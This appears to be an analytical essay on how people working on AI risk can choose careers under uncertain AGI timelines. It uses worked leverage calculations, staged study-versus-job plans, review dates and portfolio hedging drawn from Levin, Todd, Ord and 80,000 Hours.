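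Levin acknowledges that these inputs are weak. Greenblatt endorsed "something like" the shares in a conversation. Levin says he crudely adapted the multipliers from a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving that had asked about something slightly different. He says they could be totally wrong, but he finds the arguments for higher ratios about as good as those for lower ones.

The arguments for extra leverage are also mostly about scenarios where AGI arrives early, but Levin applies the multiplier to all decisions before 2029, even in scenarios where AGI takes until 2040. Some of the extra leverage carries over to those later scenarios, because few people are working on the problem in 2027 whenever AGI comes. But the argument that danger is greater if AGI comes early does not apply to them. This suggests a multiplier somewhat below 3.

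### A sensitivity check

How far below 3 would it have to be? The calculations here are a separate check on Levin's example and are not his own. They count work only through 2036, since he assumes that the two options are equal after that. Let $E$ be the share of decision importance before 2029 and $L$ the share in 2029–2036. Let $m$ be the leverage multiplier on the early share and $b$ the boost from the degree, which is 0.4 in the example. The job is worth $mE + L$ and the degree is worth $(1+b)L$, so the degree wins if

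$$bL > mE.$$

With no leverage weights, $m$ is 1. The job then scores $0.15 + 0.45 = 0.60$ and the degree scores $1.4 \times 0.45 = 0.63$. The degree's 5% lead is too small to be decisive. With Levin's weights, after rescaling, the job scores 0.87 and the degree 0.61.

The break-even multiplier is $0.4 \times 0.45 / 0.15$, or 1.2. If early work is more than 20% more valuable than later work, the student should take the job. Levin's conclusion about the degree would therefore hold even if the true multiplier were well below his figure of 3. Forethought estimates that the future is worth 30–50% more if AGI comes in 2035 than in 2027. If that estimate applied in full, it would cut his multiplier to between 2 and 2.3, which is still well above 1.2.

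If the multiplier is 3, $b$ must equal 1 for the degree to break even, which means the degree must double her yearly impact. A master's probably does not do that if it only gets her promoted sooner, but it might if she needs it to be hired at all, because without it she could end up in a job that has little to do with AI policy.

The shares matter as much as the multiplier. Suppose 30% of decision importance falls before 2029 and 40% in 2029–2036. The job then scores 0.70 and the degree 0.56, even with no multiplier. If the total through 2036 stays at 60%, the job scores higher once the share before 2029 rises from 15% to just over 17%. Nobody can estimate decision importance to within two percentage points, so the version without leverage is effectively a tie. Greenblatt's shares also predate METR's study of Anthropic, which moved several forecasts earlier. Anyone who accepts those forecasts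 should probably put more than 17% before 2029, and the job then scores higher even if they reject the argument about leverage.

Two of Levin's assumptions work against the degree. One is that the 40% boost ends in 2036. Even if it lasted for all later decisions, still weighted at one third, the break-even multiplier would rise only to about 1.6, so the degree would lose at a multiplier of 3.

The other is that she achieves nothing as a student. Holly Elmore, who leads the advocacy group PauseAI US, disputes this for PhDs in the discussion below *Enough about AI timelines*. She says a PhD can be a flexible, often paid job with some authority, and that it gives students time to organise others, as she did at Harvard. With Levin's multiplier, the master's student would break even if she did 60% as much good during the course as she would have in the job. That seems unrealistic for a full-time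 taught course, but a PhD on an AI safety topic could come close, since much of it is research.

### Why another student got the opposite answer

A first-year university student did a similar calculation in an online essay and strongly favoured investing. The student compared a sprint into technical safety research with staying at university to build foundations and perhaps do some field-building, which means helping other people enter the field. The student estimated the sprint's impact at 5 units on short timelines and 2 on medium ones, and the impact of staying at university at 0 on short timelines and 50 on medium ones.

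If the two scenarios are equally likely, the sprint is worth 3.5 and the slower path 25. For the sprint to win, the probability $p$ of short timelines has to satisfy

$$5p + 2(1-p) > 50(1-p),$$

which means that $p$ must be above about 91%. The student thought that so much confidence about something this uncertain should be worrying.

The sprint's 5 and field-building's 50 belong to different scenarios, so they don't show that field-building does ten times as much good. On medium timelines, where both paths achieve something, the sprint scores 2 and field-building scores 50, which means the student assumed that investment multiplies later impact by 25, while Levin assumed a multiplier of 1.4.

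That explains nearly all of the disagreement, because the two calculations use similar figures for leverage. The student's sprint does 2.5 times as much good on short timelines as on medium ones, and Levin's multiplier is 3. If the slower path multiplied impact by only 1.4, it would score 2.8 on medium timelines, and the sprint would be the better choice whenever short timelines were more than about 14% likely. If Levin's master's multiplied impact by 25, the job would be the better choice only if the early multiplier were above 72.

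The student made up the 25, as the essay says. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gave a rough figure for the real return in an April 2025 comment on *Enough about AI timelines*. He wrote that investing in career capital, organisations or movements can give roughly ten times more leverage, which can easily make up for the chance of being too late. By leverage he meant a person's own ability to help, not the extra value of work in a particular scenario. With a tenfold return, the student's threshold falls from 91% to 78%, and investing is still the better choice under most of the forecasts.

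However, a tenfold gain takes time. In a May interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Qureshi, 2026), Todd compared a new graduate with someone who has spent ten years working up to an influential position in government. He thought the second person might have 10 or even 100 times more ability to help. If that ability grows by the same percentage each year, two years of growth would multiply her impact by about 1.6 to 2.5. With Levin's multiplier, the degree had to double her impact to break even. That threshold falls within Todd's range, so his estimate does not show whether the degree or the job is better.

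It also does not favour a degree over a job. Todd's official gained influence by working in government for ten years, and the policy student would start on that path now if she took the job. Her decision depends on how much faster the master's would move her along it, and 40% may be a fair guess. The student with the essay was comparing different things, since someone who brings ten capable people into the field adds their work to her own. A return far above 1.4 is more believable for recruiting people than for gaining a qualification.

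People may also overestimate how much preparation they need. One commenter on Kidd's post observed that a few people had made useful contributions to AI safety within their first year, though most of them already had a background in machine learning or AI. If someone can do good work after six months of study, another eighteen will add less than she expects.

Todd's own advice depends on career stage. A person's ability to help grows over time, while the leverage of work on AI falls as more people join in. Todd describes the best year to aim for as the point where the two curves cross. Strictly, the product of ability and leverage is highest when ability is growing by the same percentage each year as leverage is falling. Either way, the best year is later for a new graduate than for an established expert whose skills have levelled off.

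## Plans that still work if the forecast is wrong

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later until the start of 2026 and earlier from April, so anyone choosing a plan now should expect more changes before finishing it. In November Mowshowitz wrote that, under this kind of uncertainty, a good plan should not need more time than it would have if AI advances very fast in 2027. It also should not depend on the crucial events happening in 2027 "without a fallback if things take longer". He notes that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can shift its dates dramatically, and that companies or governments might decide to slow development.

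The policy student would spend all of 2027 and 2028 on her master's, so her plan assumes too much time. A campaigner who follows Jurkovic's 6-to-12-month advice and has no plan for 2028 has the opposite problem. But the two conditions suit a whole community better than each of its members, because if every person had to meet both, hardly anyone could train for anything, and Ord could not write his book.

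One person can hedge against a wrong forecast by giving up some value in one scenario to avoid a large loss in another. She can take a quick step first and a slower one later, choose work that does good while it builds her skills, or leave other people to prepare for some scenarios.

### The job first and the degree later

Levin compared a degree now with no degree at all, but the policy student could also take the job now and study in 2029 and 2030. The figures below extend his example and are not his own. They keep his shares of decision importance and split the 25% for 2029–2032 evenly, so that 12.5% falls in the two years of study. They also assume that the degree doubles her yearly impact, where Levin assumed a 40% boost. If $m$ is the leverage multiplier on work before 2029, the staged plan scores

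$$0.15m + 0 \times 0.125 + 2 \times (0.125 + 0.20) = 0.15m + 0.65.$$

| Plan | Score with no multiplier | Score with a multiplier of 3 | Largest loss against the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree in 2027–2028 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Job now, degree in 2029–2030 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| Job only | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The staged plan has the smallest worst-case loss, which is useful because the multiplier is so uncertain. It also has the highest average, 0.95, if she thinks the two multipliers are equally likely. Studying first is better only if the multiplier is below about 1.7.

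This depends heavily on the assumption that the degree doubles her impact. With Levin's original 40% boost and no multiplier, the staged plan scores 0.605 and the job alone 0.60, because she loses almost as much impact during two years away from work as the degree later adds. Staging is worthwhile for a qualification that leads to roles she could not otherwise get, but probably not for one that only speeds up a promotion.

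If the degree doubles her impact, studying in 2029 and 2030 is worthwhile only if the following six years have more total decision importance than those two. That is doubtful on the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, and 2029 could be a very bad year to leave a policy office. The table assumes that she goes back to university whatever happens, but she could look at the evidence in 2028 and stay in her job if AGI seemed close. This makes the staged plan somewhat better than its score suggests.

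She has that choice only if the degree is still available and she can still afford it. A leave of absence, an idea Levin raises, can help both employees and students. An employee on study leave can return to work early if events speed up, and a student on leave can return to their course if they don't. Leaving a course with no right to return is much riskier, even if the first year of work would be the same.

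Staging also works over much shorter periods. In the 80,000 Hours transcript of his May interview, Todd suggests that she take a crash course on the field, then talk to people at organisations that might hire her, then apply for jobs and for fellowships that last from three months to two years. If she gets offers, she takes the best one and reassesses a year or two later. If she gets none, she spends a year or two learning a useful skill, perhaps at a startup or in government. Todd has seen people make quite dramatic career changes this way within months, though he warns that many of the jobs are very competitive.

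#### Setting a review date

Anyone who plans to wait for evidence also needs to decide when to look at it. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a mid-2025 post by Valentine on the forum LessWrong, proposed that the AI safety community stop and seriously reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 still felt basically as it did in 2025. Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share once its price falls to a set level. Valentine expected that, without a date set in advance, people would keep concluding that timelines were a little longer than they had thought but that AGI was still just around the corner.

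Many replies to *Consider chilling out in 2028* shared its worry but disagreed with the date. One commenter said that most people they knew with reasonably short timelines considered 2032–2037 most likely, so an uneventful 2028 would be little evidence against their forecasts. Another suggested 2032 or 2034, because growth in computing power would probably slow around 2030 if AI had not transformed the world by then. A third thought the date should depend on each person's forecast, so only people who expect the world to end in 2027 should commit to relaxing in 2028.

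The personal version seems better for career plans. It also makes 2028 a more reasonable date than it was in 2025, at least for people who now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The policy student also has a practical reason to choose early 2028, since she would probably have to apply that year for a course starting in January 2029.

A date alone is not enough, though, because without a clear criterion a person can read almost any year's events as a reason to carry on. Valentine admitted to not knowing how to define "basically like it does today". The student could write down now what would persuade her to stay in the job, such as a leading AI company cutting most of its human researchers because its models do the work better.

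### Work that pays off along the way

Holly Elmore argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that most updates to AGI forecasts are not relevant to decisions "if you have a strong intervention", though she grants that a careful forecast can be worth making. Her example is the campaign for an indefinite pause on frontier AI development, whose demand is the same whether AGI is two years away or ten.

She describes people who abandon a project that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for a faster one, which usually turns out to be worse. She thinks they wrongly assume that work counts only if they complete it before the median date, and that they should instead add up the good a project does over its whole life.

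Leaving a project because AGI may arrive before it peaks can be a mistake even if AGI does arrive that early. Suppose a project would do 1 unit of good in 2027, 2 in 2028 and 4 in 2029, and AGI arrives at the end of 2028. Someone who stays with the project does 3 units by then. Someone who leaves, spends the first four months of 2027 looking for another project, and then does 1.5 units a year does only 2.5.

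Elmore's example came from PauseAI, where some supporters think protests and in-person organising take too long and that the group should try to go viral online. She thinks the protests have an effect all along, including by attracting that online attention. She makes a similar point about people who tell her a PhD is "obviously" ruled out, as if they could have no impact until they graduate.

*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, an older forum post, supports her view. It treats a PhD as more like an entry-level research job than extra years of school, and cites a thesis and a paper by two PhD students as clearly valuable research. But it also warns that the first year or two of an American PhD can be mostly classes. If timelines are short, those years matter most for someone starting in 2027, so a PhD is a much better hedge in countries where students start research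 immediately.

The value of some kinds of work also depends less on when AGI arrives. Delaney thinks US government policy work matters on nearly all timelines, policy work inside AI companies can matter on very short ones, and policy work in China or in middle powers (influential countries other than the US and China) matters more on medium and longer ones. If the policy student's job is in the US government, it therefore meets both of Mowshowitz's conditions reasonably well, because it has some chance of being useful in 2027 and the experience makes her more useful later.

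A student can apply the same idea to skills. In *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, the first-year student whose calculation favoured investing suggests combining skills that are useful immediately with foundations that take longer to become useful. For example, the student already speaks Chinese, which could help with international coordination on AI.

Elmore's argument is weaker for career choices than for projects, and she partly accepts this. When career advisers objected to her post, she replied that planning a career is one of the better reasons to think about timelines, and that her complaint was mainly about how people choose interventions. A campaigner can keep asking for a pause whatever the forecast, but someone deciding whether to spend two years on a taught course has to form some view of how AI might develop in that time.

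### Dividing the work among people

Ord compares governments to a mayor whose town lies near a volcano. Some experts think it could erupt within a year, others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them. Different people can work on the evacuation plan and the earthworks.

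Ord calls the spread of AI work across scenarios a portfolio. In his essay for Forethought, he recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge against early AI by putting somewhat more effort into short timelines than the probabilities alone would justify. He thinks people who already work on AI risk do this, and may even have started to bet on AI coming early. A community that hedges still puts serious effort into the later scenarios, while one that bets on early AI would have little ready if AGI came in 2040. Ord is not sure which the community is doing now, because it is hard to know what everybody is working on.

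The slow work he worries about includes:

- founding a research field, an organisation or a movement
- writing a book or doing foundational research
- completing a PhD or making a major career change
- rising through a government or another large organisation
- training promising students

Ord gives two examples from his own life. In 2009, he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. He still meets people who work on these risks because they read it. Both examples are successes picked in hindsight, so they show how much such projects can achieve but not how often they succeed.

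Toby Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), a July interview, he estimates that the risk of being too late could cut the expected value of a five-year project by 20% or even half. That loss matters little if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative.

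It is harder to accept for more ordinary projects, especially if quick work has extra leverage when AGI comes early. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that AGI arrives before the slow project pays off, and that quick work does $m$ times as much good in that case as it would if AGI came later. The slow project is then better only if its payoff is more than

$$1 + \frac{mp}{1-p}$$

times what the quick work would achieve on the longer timeline. With $m = 3$, the threshold is 1.75 when $p$ is 20% and 4 when $p$ is 50%. (This comparison is not Ord's.) A new organisation that multiplies her impact by ten passes easily in both cases, while a master's that doubles it passes only in the first.

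In the most detailed reply to the Forethought essay, a commenter accepts Ord's broad distribution but still recommends that most people focus on short timelines. The commenter gives a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, and expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer well to longer ones. Another commenter doubts that the community is hedged against early AI at all, because they had seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment if AGI came soon.

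#### Delaney's percentile

Delaney tentatively recommends aiming at the 30th percentile of the timeline distribution, the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will have arrived. In Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026, that date was around the start of 2029, about a year before his median. Ord gives about a 20% chance within five years and has a median of 2038, so his 30th percentile falls around 2033. Their medians are eight years apart, but Delaney's rule gives target dates only about four years apart, with the caveat that the two are forecasting slightly different milestones.

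The rule is a useful default, but it reduces a wide distribution to one date, and Delaney calls it very simplistic. Delaney also wants people in different positions to specialise in different timelines, even if they agree about the probabilities. Staff at the leading AI companies and in key government roles would focus on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones.

#### When one person should hedge

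Ord likewise says that individuals do not each need to hedge against every timeline. People who can achieve something now should keep at it, and those with a rare chance to build an institution or become influential over a decade should not give it up because AI might arrive first.

A group can do more good if its members specialise, as another made-up example shows. Suppose a person who does only quick work achieves 4 units of good if AGI comes in 2027 and 1 if it comes in 2040, and a person who does only slow work achieves 0 and 10. Someone who splits her time might achieve 1.5 and 3, because she never gets very good at the quick work and leaves the slow work half finished. Two people who both split their time would achieve 3 in the early case and 6 in the late one. Two specialists, one of each kind, would do better in both cases, achieving 4 and 11.

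Someone who splits her time between preparing for early and late AGI will make progress too slowly to be ready if it arrives in 2027, and her expertise will be too shallow if it arrives in 2040. She may still choose this plan because it assures her that she will never have wasted a decade. Ord warns against choosing for that reason. People dread feeling like a "chump" if AI makes years of their work obsolete, but that feeling does not mean they made the wrong decision.

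A personal hedge still makes sense when it requires little sacrifice, as with a job that does good now and also builds career capital. It also makes sense for someone who does not yet know what she is good at, since she can find out by trying different kinds of work for a year or two. She may also need savings or a qualification she can use elsewhere, because the community's portfolio will not cover her living expenses if AGI takes until 2040.

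Another problem is that nobody manages the field's portfolio of projects. A passage quoted in the replies to Valentine explains that this can leave gaps even if everyone shares a correct forecast. If each funder supports the few projects at the top of the same list, they will all pay for work that helps within ten years and leave work that helps in thirty unfunded. Someone who sees such a gap and has the skills to fill it should probably do so, even if her own forecast favours something else. Spotting such a gap is easier for a large funder than for a student, who has little idea what everybody else is doing.

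### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

Organisations that advise many people have more reason to hedge than any one of their readers, because a mistake in their advice affects many careers at once. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours nonetheless chose to hedge less. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* announced that the organisation would concentrate on helping people make the transition to AGI go well, and do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off. It also encouraged readers to check whether their plans matched their best-guess timelines and to consider work that pays off sooner, though it did not think everybody should work on AI.

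Until January 2026, the announcement referred to AGI by 2030. 80,000 Hours then changed this to "within the next decade", explaining that it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though it gave neither period more than a 50% chance. A reader who had built her whole plan around 2030 would have had to revise it within a year, and METR's evidence in November would have moved her back toward an earlier date.

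By May 2026, Todd was describing three scenarios. In the first, AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows by about 2030. In the second, bottlenecks delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the third, computing power becomes too expensive to keep scaling up and AI plateaus, possibly for several decades. He told 80,000 Hours listeners that most people should not assume it is "three years or nothing", although he saw a case for much more urgency than ten years ago.

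Todd suggests that younger people focus on the second scenario and established people on the first. Combining his figures with Levin's multiplier shows how two people with the same forecast can reach different answers. Suppose a graduate's ability to help grows tenfold over ten years, or about 26% a year, while a senior official already has ten times her current ability and stays at that level. Suppose also that the crucial decisions will be made in either 2027 or 2033, and that the same work has three times as much leverage in 2027 as in 2033.

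The graduate would do $1 \times 3 = 3$ units of good a year in 2027 and about $4 \times 1 = 4$ in 2033, while the official would do 30 and 10. If each can prepare for only one of those years, the graduate should choose 2027 only if she thinks it is more than about 57% likely, but the official should choose it at anything above 25%. Erdil puts the chance of expert-beating AI before 2029 at about 20%, and at that estimate both would choose 2033. At 40%, the official would choose 2027 and the graduate 2033. Kokotajlo's answer of more than 50% is close to the graduate's threshold, so her choice between preparing and acting now may depend on a difference of a few percentage points, which is more precise than any forecaster can be.
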